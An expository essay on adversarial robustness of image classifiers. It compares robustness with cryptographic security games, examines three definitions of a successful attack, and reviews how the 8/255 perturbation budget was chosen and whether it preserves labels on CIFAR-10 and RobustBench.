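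The adversary can also submit x unchanged, and wins if h misclassifies it or abstains. Garg and colleagues call a classifier computationally robust with risk R if every polynomial-size adversary wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount.

They then built a problem in which limiting the attacker's computing time makes a large difference. The construction starts from any classifier with a small ordinary error α that an attacker can raise to a much larger β by making small changes to the inputs. Each input is then extended to have three parts: the original data, a short digital signature of that data, and the public key for checking the signature. Signing requires a private key, and nobody without it can efficiently produce a valid signature for new data. The public key is stored in an error-correcting code, so it can be recovered even after many of the encoded bits have changed.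 The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. It returns the old classifier's label if the signature is valid and abstains otherwise.

An efficient attacker has three options, and none of them works:

- Changing only the signature leaves the data alone, so the label stays the same or the classifier abstains.
- Changing the data requires a new valid signature, which the attacker cannot compute.
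- Replacing the public key with one whose private key the attacker knows would work, but the error-correcting code makes this exceed the budget.

The attacker's success therefore stays within a negligible amount of α. An attacker with unlimited time can change the data and then try every possible signature until one is valid. Suppose the budget is 1,000 bits, the signature has 100 bits and the old classifier fails after a change of 5 bits. The altered input then differs from the original in at most 105 bits, well within the budget. Finding it may mean searching through 2¹⁰⁰ signatures, so although many adversarial examples exist, nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

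A second construction works without abstention, but only for a specially designed problem. On that problem, efficient attackers have almost no success, while attackers with unlimited computation can reduce the classifier's accuracy to that of a coin toss. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, and the examples can be generated and the distances checked efficiently, then some problems in NP must be hard on average.

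We can infer little about images from this result, because the signature provides all of the protection. The old classifier is as fragile as before, and a photograph taken in the street has no signature. The protection also depends on requiring the attacker to stay close to a given input. Every input carries its own key pair, so that anyone can generate examples of the problem. An attacker who could submit any input could therefore create a new key pair, sign an image that fools the old classifier and submit it. Garg and colleagues present the construction as the first proof that computational hardness can help at all. They concede that one might consider their problem ad hoc, and they leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit from such hardness.

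Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker submit any inputs, with no required starting point, and let the defender flag inputs as suspicious. They proved that every efficiently learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers or a single attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders with inputs that do not stand out from natural ones. "Sufficiently small" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources, so a party with a million units beats opponents with fewer than about a thousand. The theorem covers image classification if the task is learnable in their sense, but it does not establish which of the two exists there.

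Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, come closer to a reduction for real images. They train many two-way classifiers, each on a random division of the classes into two groups, and keep the divisions secret like a key. Each class then has its own pattern of expected outputs. The system returns the class whose pattern best matches the actual outputs and abstains if no pattern is close enough. Their reduction shows that anyone who can fool the whole system can also find a change that fools a single random classifier with high probability, without querying that classifier. They assume that no permitted change reliably fools a random classifier in this way.

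If every permitted change fails against at least 30% of the random classifiers, and the system tolerates 5% wrong answers before it abstains, the bound on the attacker's success is about 0.00005 with 500 classifiers and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 1,000, so the number of classifiers behaves as a security parameter should. But the proof covers only attackers who send all their queries in one batch, and the only evidence for the assumption is two attacks on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, there are only 256 ways to divide the eight classes that are neither the true label nor the attacker's target. An attacker could train a classifier for each and search for a change that fools nearly all of them.

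### How far the comparison holds

| | Encryption (IND-CPA) | Norm-bounded robustness, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | everything except the key | everything |
| Permitted actions | encrypt any messages | change a given image by at most ε |
| Winning | tell apart two messages of one's choice | get any wrong label |
| Trivial success | 1/2 | ordinary test error |
| What lowers success | a longer key | no general equivalent |
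| Adversaries covered | every efficient algorithm | attacks tried so far, or all changes within ε if certified |

The most important difference is in the permitted actions. IND-CPA deliberately gives the adversary more power and an easier task than a real eavesdropper has. The adversary can have messages of its choice encrypted under the same key, which an eavesdropper usually cannot do, and it only has to tell two known messages apart, which is easier than reading an intercepted one. Any method that worked for the eavesdropper would also win the game, so a proof that nobody can win covers the eavesdropper too. Cryptographers have also proved that IND-CPA security is equivalent to semantic security, which is what people wanted from encryption in the first place. Semantic security means that the ciphertext reveals no information about the message to an efficient adversary.

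The norm-bounded threat model follows the same policy for knowledge and partly for the goal, since the attacker knows everything and any wrong label counts. It does the opposite for actions, allowing only changes within ε. The game excludes cropping a banned picture or choosing another one, so a classifier could withstand every allowed change and still fail against someone who does either. No theorem connects robustness within a norm ball to resistance against the attackers a website faces, as one connects IND-CPA to semantic security.

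Cryptographic games also leave out attacks. Keeler and Smyth warn that a secure election scheme does not guarantee a secure voting system, because the scheme is only the protocol and the system is its implementation. IND-CPA omits attackers who can get ciphertexts decrypted, and counter mode is secure under IND-CPA but not against these attackers. Cryptographers responded by defining a stronger game that allows the attacker more actions, and proved that any scheme secure in the stronger game is also secure in the weaker one. The usual L∞ and L2 norm balls are not ordered this way, because neither contains the other, so robustness within one need not imply robustness within the other. A norm ball could still be treated as the first in a series of increasingly strong games.

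Robust accuracy also has no agreed baseline. Against a model with the average scores from Bunzel's comparison, the attacker wins on 46.56% of images, but would win on 12.51% without changing anything. Villa and colleagues define the advantage against an AI system as the adversary's success rate minus the system's failure rate without an attack, which would give 34 percentage points here. Fenaux and Kerschbaum square both rates before subtracting, which gives 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the attacker's advantage is far from negligible by either measure.

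There is no standard way to reduce an attacker's success rate against a classifier to a negligible level. The owner of a cipher can choose a longer key, which adds a little computation for the owner and far more for the attacker, but a classifier has no equivalent setting. Lowering ε raises the reported robust accuracy only by assuming a weaker attacker. Garg and colleagues' problem does have a suitable parameter, since longer signing keys make forgery harder, but an ordinary image classifier doesn't use signatures.

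The best robustness results are stronger in one respect than those in cryptography. A certificate holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and needs no unproved assumption about hard problems, a guarantee that is impossible for encryption with keys shorter than the message.

The best argument for the analogy is that an exact rule lets anyone refute a claim. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), AI agents receive a cryptographic algorithm, choose a security game they expect to win and write an attack script. The benchmark runs the script and counts how many games it wins, so nobody has to judge whether the attack is realistic or clever. The same is true of norm-bounded robustness. When an adapted attack lowered a RobustBench entry's score, the only questions were whether the altered images were within the budget and whether the model mislabelled them. A claim that a filter resists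 "realistic attackers" is much harder to refute, because the filter's designers can reply that the attack was unrealistic.

Garg and colleagues trace this property to the challenger, which must run the game efficiently, including checking who has won. In the norm-bounded game, it can do this by reusing the starting image's label. If the attacker may submit any picture, somebody has to decide what the new picture shows. Villa and colleagues face this problem in their game for AI systems, where the adversary wins by causing an output that is incorrect, useless or harmful. They assume a test that recognises such outputs, but state that nobody can implement it.

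## What counts as an error: three definitions of a successful attack

Judging an attack by the starting image's label can give the wrong verdict, because the classifier has labelled a different image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of success in the literature. Let h be the classifier, c the true labelling, x the original input and x′ the changed one. The definitions compare h(x′) with three different labels:

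| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the classifier changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the answer differs from the original's true label |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the answer is wrong for the changed input |

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition, and Mądry and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition, so named because it treats x′ as a damaged copy of x from which the classifier should still recover x's label. Under the error-region definition, the attacker tries to move an input into the error region, which is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

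### An example on the number line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the true label is 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x < 0. A classifier places the boundary at 0.2 instead, so its error region is 0 ≤ x < 0.2. The attacker receives x = −0.1, which the classifier correctly labels 0, and may move it by up to 0.5.

If the attacker moves the input to 0.1, its true label becomes 1 but the classifier still outputs 0. The attack succeeds under the error-region definition because the classifier is now wrong. It fails under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions because 0 was both the classifier's earlier output and the original input's true label. If the attacker moves the input to 0.3 instead, the true label and the output both become 1. The attack then succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, even though the classifier is right.

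Both cases can arise for a filter that blocks banned pictures. If someone pastes a banned symbol into a harmless photograph and gets it past the filter, they have fooled the filter, but only the error region definition counts this as an attack. The other two definitions count it as an attack when someone crops the banned part out of a picture and the filter correctly lets the rest through.

The ranking of whole classifiers also depends on the definition. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the budget is still 0.5. The last three columns give the share of inputs from which an attacker can succeed.

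| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (1 from 0 upwards) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Slightly wrong (1 from 0.2 upwards) | 10% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Constant (always 0) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The constant classifier never changes its answer, so it is perfect under the prediction-change definition even though it is wrong half the time. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, avoid this definition partly for this reason. The corrupted-instance definition does not distinguish the three classifiers, because the budget is too large for the problem. The definition requires the answer 0 everywhere within 0.5 of −0.1 and the answer 1 everywhere within 0.5 of 0.1, and these ranges overlap.

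### When the definitions agree

If no permitted change alters the true label, then c(x′) equals c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are the same. The prediction-change definition agrees with them if the classifier also labels the original input correctly. Suppose that in the example the budget is 0.2 and no inputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The attacker then cannot move any input across 0. Under all three definitions, the attacker succeeds on exactly the inputs from 0.3 up to 0.4, by moving them below 0.2.

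Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, expect the three definitions to be nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers label most originals correctly and small changes rarely alter the true label. That depends on the budget, though, and experimenters have produced permitted changes that do alter the true label.

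Some papers include one of these assumptions in their definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses prediction change but requires the classifier to have labelled the original input correctly, which makes the definition equivalent to corrupted instance on those inputs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples, as one would want, but the definition also excludes the move to 0.1, where the classifier makes a mistake.

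Only the error-region definition fits the broad meaning of an adversarial example, which doesn't require an original input. The original x appears only in the distance limit, not in the error condition h(x′) ≠ c(x′). For a spam message written from scratch, there is no h(x) or c(x) to compare with, but people can still judge whether the filter misclassified it.

### A label for every changed input

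Researchers seldom measure success by the error-region definition because it requires the true label of each input the attacker creates. This takes a labelling oracle, a source of the true label for any input, which for images means asking people. Suppose an evaluator runs a 50-step attack on 1,000 images. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the 1,000 labels that come with the images. Under the error-region definition, checking for success at every step could take 50,000 new labels. The attack would also be harder to steer because human judgement provides no gradient.

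Wang and colleagues adopt the corrupted-instance definition because they consider the error-region definition "typically not measurable". Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, does the same for the same reason. Even people may be unable to provide the labels that the error-region definition requires. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, recall a 1992 experiment in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label, many of which looked meaningless to them.

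Benchmarks therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, as does the usual formula for robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues adopted it for RobustBench and took their perturbation budgets from earlier papers, assuming that the true label should not change within those budgets. Bunzel still relied on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026. Papers often describe one definition in words and use another in their formulas. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a new attack, describes adversarial examples as inputs that mislead a model into incorrect predictions, but its formula compares the model's prediction with the label of the original input.

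Diochnos and colleagues accept that prediction change and corrupted instance may serve as approximations when nobody can label x′, but they want to keep the definition of success separate from the method of estimating it. These approximations can be too high or too low if the true label can change. In the number-line example, corrupted instance gives 50% for both classifiers, while error region gives 0% for the perfect classifier and 60% for the slightly wrong one.

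### Bit strings, where every true label is known

To see how much the definitions can differ, Diochnos and colleagues chose a problem in which a computer can look up every true label. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The true label is 1 if every bit in a certain set is 1, and the learner has to identify the set. They measured how many bits an attacker has to flip on average.

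One experiment used strings of 100 bits. The learner starts with a set of all 100 bits and removes a bit whenever a training string labeled 1 has a 0 in that position. If the true set has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is labeled 1. The 7,232 training strings almost never include such a string, so the learner almost always removes nothing. The resulting classifier outputs 1 only for the string of all ones, and it is almost always right because the label 1 is so rare.

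To change this classifier's answer, an attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. A successful attack requires this under both the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions. Under the error region definition, the average is only about 10 flips, because the attacker only needs to turn on the 20 bits in the true set. The true label is then 1 while the classifier still answers 0. The 50-flip attack ends at the string of all ones, which the classifier labels correctly.

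If the true set has 8 bits, the learner identifies it exactly, so flipping bits can never cause a mistake. But under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, an attacker still succeeds after about 4 flips on average.

They also proved general bounds. Let |h| be the number of bits the classifier checks, |c| the number that determine the true label, and m the smaller of the two. If the classifier is imperfect, the average number of flips is

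- exactly |h|/2 + 2^−|h| under prediction change,
- between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2 under corrupted instance,
- between m/16 and m + 1 under error region.

The three measures differ widely only when the classifier checks many more bits than the true labeling rule does. They were much closer with another learning algorithm, whose classifiers never checked more bits than the true rule.

### A bound for every classifier

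Diochnos and colleagues then adopted error region and proved a result for every classification problem on uniformly distributed bit strings and every imperfect classifier. For a classifier that starts with an error of 1%, the following numbers of flips are always enough:

| Attacker's aim | Flips, for any n | Flips, as n grows large |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the error to 50% | 1.52√n | 1.17√n |
| Raise the error to 99% | 3.04√n | 2.34√n |
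| Make every answer wrong (average per string) | 1.53√n | 1.17√n |

For an initial error μ of at most one half, the general bound on the number of bit flips for reaching 50% error is √(n ln(1/μ)/2). With 10,000 bits and an initial error of 1%, calculating the number directly, without the bound, gives about 117 flips, or 1.2% of the string.

The proof depends on how quickly a set of strings grows when one adds all its neighbours. The error region contains 1% of the strings, and the attacker succeeds from any string within r flips of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, sets like "all strings with at most k ones" grow slowest. In strings of 10,000 bits, the number of ones averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the 1% with the fewest ones have up to about 4,884. With 117 flips, an attacker can reach this set from any string with up to about 5,001 ones, and half of all strings meet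 that condition. Any other error region of the same size grows at least as fast.

The bound holds only under the error-region definition. Suppose the true label is 1 for 1% of the strings and a classifier always answers 0, so its ordinary error is 1%. The attacker's success rate is then 0% under the prediction-change definition and 1% under the corrupted-instance definition, however many bits the attacker flips. Under the error-region definition, it reaches 50% after about 1.17√n flips.

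Other proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable use a different definition and so reach a different conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a proof by Shafahi and co-workers that uses the prediction-change definition. It applies even to perfect classifiers if the inputs are spread smoothly enough over the space of possible images. When a perfect classifier changes its answer, the true label must have changed too, so the classifier has made no mistake on these examples. Liu warns that researchers often confuse the definitions and then make claims that only appear to contradict each other.

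Neither proof necessarily applies to photographs, as Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Most proofs of this kind assume that the classes are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by scaling the same pictures to many resolutions, and found instead that each class occupies a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Adversarial examples still became easier to make at higher resolutions, so the proofs may predict the right trend for images without explaining it.

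### How much training data robustness needs

The definition also determines whether robust learning looks impossible or no harder than ordinary learning. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) used the error-region definition and let the attacker flip a single bit of the input. They proved that, without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, no learner can guarantee robustness from a reasonable number of examples, except on trivial problems.

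In their simplest case, the correct label is given by one of two rules: it equals either the first bit of the string or the second. These two bits always match in the training data, so no amount of data is enough to determine which rule is correct. The attacker flips one of the two bits, so the rules give the new string different labels. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of the rules, so its error-region risk, averaged over the two rules, is at least 50%.

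Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, used the corrupted-instance definition and proved nearly the opposite. They showed that robust learning needs at most a constant multiple of the examples that ordinary learning needs, whatever changes the attacker may make. Their method trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their answers.

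The two theorems are compatible because they use different standards for the learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the learned classifier with the most robust one in a given class. In the two-bit case, even the true labelling has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%, because flipping the bit it depends on always changes the label. The other candidate does no better, so a learner that matches the best classifier in the class still has a risk of 100%. The guarantee is useful only when some classifier in the class has a low corrupted-instance risk, which requires that permitted changes rarely change the true label.

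The definitions also give different results for more natural problems. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved that under the error-region definition, the number of examples needed to learn to separate two classes with a flat boundary can grow exponentially with the number of input values. This holds even when inputs follow a normal distribution and the changes are small relative to the input. Earlier results under the corrupted-instance definition had found only polynomial growth.

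Most theory uses the corrupted-instance definition, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the most widely used. Gourdeau and colleagues use the error-region definition. Their 2022 paper gives the learner an oracle that checks whether its classifier agrees with the truth everywhere within a given radius of a training example. They can construct robust learners for some classes of problems if the radius equals the attacker's budget, but if it is even slightly smaller, robust learning without assumptions about the inputs remains impossible for many classes.

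They advise choosing the definition to suit the problem. The corrupted-instance definition may suit problems whose classes are far apart, and the error-region definition may suit problems where many inputs lie close to the true boundary. The error-region definition suits a filter for banned pictures if people test its rules by sending pictures that only just break them.

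## How the perturbation budget of 8/255 was chosen and what it commits to

A benchmark can reuse its images' original labels only if the perturbation budget is too small to change what any image shows. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Researchers have given three reasons for such budgets: image files cannot record the change, people barely notice it, or the correct label stays the same. These reasons support different numbers, and none leads specifically to 8/255.

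### From one step of an image file to eight

Goodfellow and colleagues used three budgets in 2014. For the panda image they used 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale, which fits their argument about the precision of image files. They justified 0.25 on MNIST by noting that its pixels are nearly all black or white, but that would support other values equally well, since a black pixel raised by 0.4 is still closer to black than to white. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 and gave no reason. They had rescaled those images, so 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps in the original file.

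The argument from precision applies only to changes smaller than one step (1/255), so it doesn't cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight steps and which any image file can record. It is still the clearest of the three arguments, because it needs no judgement about what people see.

By 2016 the usual reason for choosing a budget was human perception. Carlini and Wagner described the budget of the fast gradient sign method as small enough to be "undetectable". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, gave a reason for a specific limit. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 50,000 images with budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. The single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell to almost zero at 128, where the noise also made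 the pictures unrecognisable to people.

They kept the budget at or below 16 for their remaining experiments. They wrote that people perceive such changes only "as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and that attacks already caused many errors in this range. The second reason was experimental, since the budget had to be large enough for the attacks to work.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommends drawing a new budget between 0 and the same limit of 16 for every training image, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. Google Brain then organised a competition between attacks and defences for the 2017 NIPS conference, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The organisers divided the images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12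 or 16. They did not explain in the rules why they chose these four values.

In the same year, Mądry and colleagues chose a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They wanted the set of permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and they pointed to earlier work that treats the L∞ ball as a natural choice. This gives a reason for the shape of the set but not for its radius. They also called for more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity.

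The budget of 8/255 probably spread along with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, who invited other researchers to attack the networks in a public challenge. According to Croce and colleagues, it became common to test new L∞ attacks on these networks and on the models of one other group. Anyone comparing a new attack with older ones on these networks had to use the same budget.

When Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020, they adopted 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They set 4/255 for ImageNet and added an L2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets. They took these sizes from earlier papers, on the assumption that perturbations within them preserve the true label. Such perturbations can still be noticeable, since a person can see noise all over a photograph of a horse and still recognize the horse.

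Precedent still largely determines the budget. In *SORA*, which presents a faster method of adversarial training, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) set it to 8/255 "unless otherwise stated" and follow the training setup of a 2020 paper. Their description of the experiments gives no reason for the size. They use the same budget on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, although they remark that its classes lie closer together than those of CIFAR-10 and that its textures are finer. Both facts are reasons to check whether a change of 8/255 preserves the label there. Their method reaches 84.88% ordinary accuracy and 35.54% robust accuracy on PathMNIST, but the robust accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors come from changes that would also confuse a pathologist.

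### What fits inside the budget

A change of 8/255 is about 3.1% of the range from black to white. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) can move up or down by as many as eight levels, so it has 17 possible settings. Unless some values are already close to 0 or 255, the attacker can choose among 17³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. The classifier fails on the original image if it mislabels any of them.

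If the attacker moves every value by the full amount, the result is a corner of the L∞ ball. Its L2 distance from the original is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

The two standard budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, describe quite different attackers. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the L2 budget. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly over the image can change each value by only 2.3/255, but one who concentrates it on a single colour value of one pixel can change that value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L∞ budget allows.

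The ImageNet budget of 4/255 lets an attacker move an image 3.5 times as far in L2 distance as the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, even though each value may change only half as much. This is because ImageNet images are larger. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing every one by the full 4/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 6.1.

Many harmless changes fall outside the budget. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, and the border moves by one pixel. A column of 32 pixels switches from black to white, so 96 values change by 1.0 each. Each change is about 32 times the L∞ budget, and the total L2 distance of 9.8 is nearly 20 times the usual L2 budget, but people would still see the same thing in the picture. Brightening every pixel by 4% of the range also exceeds the budget.

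Some harmful changes fall within the 8/255 budget. Suppose a grey ship stands in fog and is 16 levels darker than the fog at every point. An attacker can make the ship disappear by lightening it by eight levels and darkening the fog by eight. The benchmark's correct label is still "ship". The budget is therefore too generous for this picture, even though it is far too strict for the black-and-white border.

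### Whether people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how well people detect adversarial perturbations. They recruited 330 participants online and showed each of them 50 images, 224 pixels square. The images were ten photographs of birds, each shown in its original form and in four versions attacked with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants had to decide whether each image had been altered.

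In Redgrave and Czajka's study, participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They noticed changes of 4/255 in most cases and changes of 8/255 in more than 80%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that people may notice changes of 8/255 too easily for these to count as truly successful attacks, and that robustness to smaller changes deserves more attention.

The conditions made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use, such as scrolling through a website. Before the test, participants saw an original next to a version attacked at 8/255, and then another original next to a version attacked at 1/255. They knew that some pictures would be altered, and they saw several versions of the same bird. Each photograph also had 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the result bears more directly on the ImageNet budget of 4/255. At that budget, people who are looking for alterations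 can still notice most of them.

Even so, the survey makes it hard to keep calling 8/255 imperceptible. How much this matters depends on whether anybody inspects the inputs. Redgrave and Czajka consider systems whose human operators could spot an anomaly. Slight visible noise doesn't hinder someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, because nobody checks the picture before it appears. People can also notice the noise and still recognise the bird, so the survey doesn't settle whether the original label is still correct.

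### Whether the label survives

The best evidence on that question comes from the group that built the leading model on RobustBench. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why nobody had solved robustness on a collection as simple as CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted formulas to the results. With artificial pictures of perfect quality, two of their three formulas reduce to

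$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

L is the loss, which combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Larger networks and more training images shrink the first two terms but not E.

A larger network trained using these formulas reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from the previous record of 71.07%, and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

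To find out why there should be a limit below 100%, the research team examined the 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the network. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, each labelled all the attacked pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals too. The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid.

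In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most human raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The other invalid pictures no longer showed anything clear.

The human raters gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures, and GPT-4 did so for 44.12%. If we assume that both would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, the raters' average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46% and GPT-4's is 85.31%.

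These figures are rough. There were only three raters, which Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and all three had a stake in the result because they came from the team that trained the network. They also made mistakes on the original pictures, although they did about 25% better on those than on the attacked versions. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. The validity rule ignores this, so it may reject too many pictures. It also errs towards accepting too many, since one confident and correct rater was enough to make a picture valid.

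The 90.46% also doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack, because AutoAttack designed the images to fool the network. An attacker who could target the raters might fool them more often. The agreement between the human figure and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, since the human figure is an optimistic estimate for people whom nobody attacked, and the plateau is an extrapolation from finite experiments to unlimited resources.

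Whatever the exact count, the true label apparently changes within the budget for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 pictures, though Croce and colleagues had assumed it should stay the same. That share may grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pictures produced by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily than those produced by attacking ordinary networks.

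Which definition of success is used now affects the leading score. On 39% of the invalid pictures, about 284, the network agreed with most of the human raters about what the altered picture shows. If the raters are right, these answers are correct under the error-region definition. Counting them as correct would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 76.5% at most, since the attacker could then look for other changes to the same images that do fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose removing the invalid pictures from the test. The network then scores 79.49% on the remaining 9,273, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

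### The leaderboard in 2026

Bunzel collected the RobustBench entries in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. The highest AutoAttack scores were as follows:

| Images | Budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% |

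The four highest scores all come from one method, MeanSparse. But an attack adapted to it has lowered its score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 below Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. The other three scores may fall too if someone adapts an attack to those models.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017, against a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and the leading entry in March 2021 had 66.56%. The top score rose by about seven points over the next three years, and the entries that Bunzel found show no gain after 2024.

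### What a researcher accepts along with the number

A budget of 8/255 sets the same limit for a faint ship as for a sharp black-and-white pattern, and for separating aeroplanes from frogs as for choosing among the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Redgrave and Czajka used this budget to train networks by Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of 200 bird species. At 8/255, one type of network had 45.52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.23% on CIFAR-100, while the better of two bird networks had 5.68%. The bird network was of a different type, worked on larger images and had only 37.44% accuracy on unperturbed images. Still, telling similar birds apart depends on fine detail, which a change of 8/255 can disturb much more easily than it can make an aeroplane look like a frog.

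The score also measures robust accuracy at only one budget. Failing after a change of 1/255 counts the same as failing after 7/255, and withstanding 20/255 counts no more than withstanding 8/255. A method that mainly helps against small changes will therefore look poor, even if those are the changes that people don't notice. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, Redgrave and Czajka's own method beat Mądry and colleagues' by 1.2 points at 1/255 but lost by 9 points at 8/255.

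Networks can even adapt to the specific budget used in training. Teymourian and colleagues examined a network that had been through single-step adversarial training with a fixed budget of 8/255. When they moved images along the attack's direction, it remained accurate after a change of 6/255 but failed after 2/255. It had learned to classify images where its training examples lay but had become worse in between. Testing with PGD exposes this failure because PGD also searches inside the ball, but it does not test changes outside the ball. In their report on the competition, Kurakin and colleagues warn that a network trained within an L∞ ball may not resist large changes to background pixels, even when people can easily recognise the altered images.

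A score of 100% would not be desirable. If the 727 pictures have lost their original label, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most 92.7% on the attacked test set. A classifier could score higher only by keeping the original label, such as "horse", on pictures in which people no longer see a horse. A common defence of the benchmark, made by Croce and colleagues, is that robustness to small Lp changes is necessary but not sufficient. But it is necessary only when the changes preserve the label, and 8/255 is large enough to change the label of some CIFAR-10 pictures.

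### The case for a shared number

Without an agreed budget, each group could choose the budget at which its own method looks best, and nobody could rank the results. Before RobustBench, it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which merely made the usual attacks fail. Croce and colleagues could test more than 120 models under the same rules because developers had largely trained them for the same few budgets. They criticised an earlier benchmark partly for testing defences under threat models other than those used in training. The common standard also helped its critics, since Bartoldson and colleagues found the invalid pictures by examining the errors that remained after a record score on the standard test.

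Croce and colleagues add that robustness to Lp perturbations is useful outside security. For example, it can make a network's decisions easier to interpret and its knowledge easier to transfer to new tasks. These benefits depend little on whether a real attacker would be limited to 8/255.

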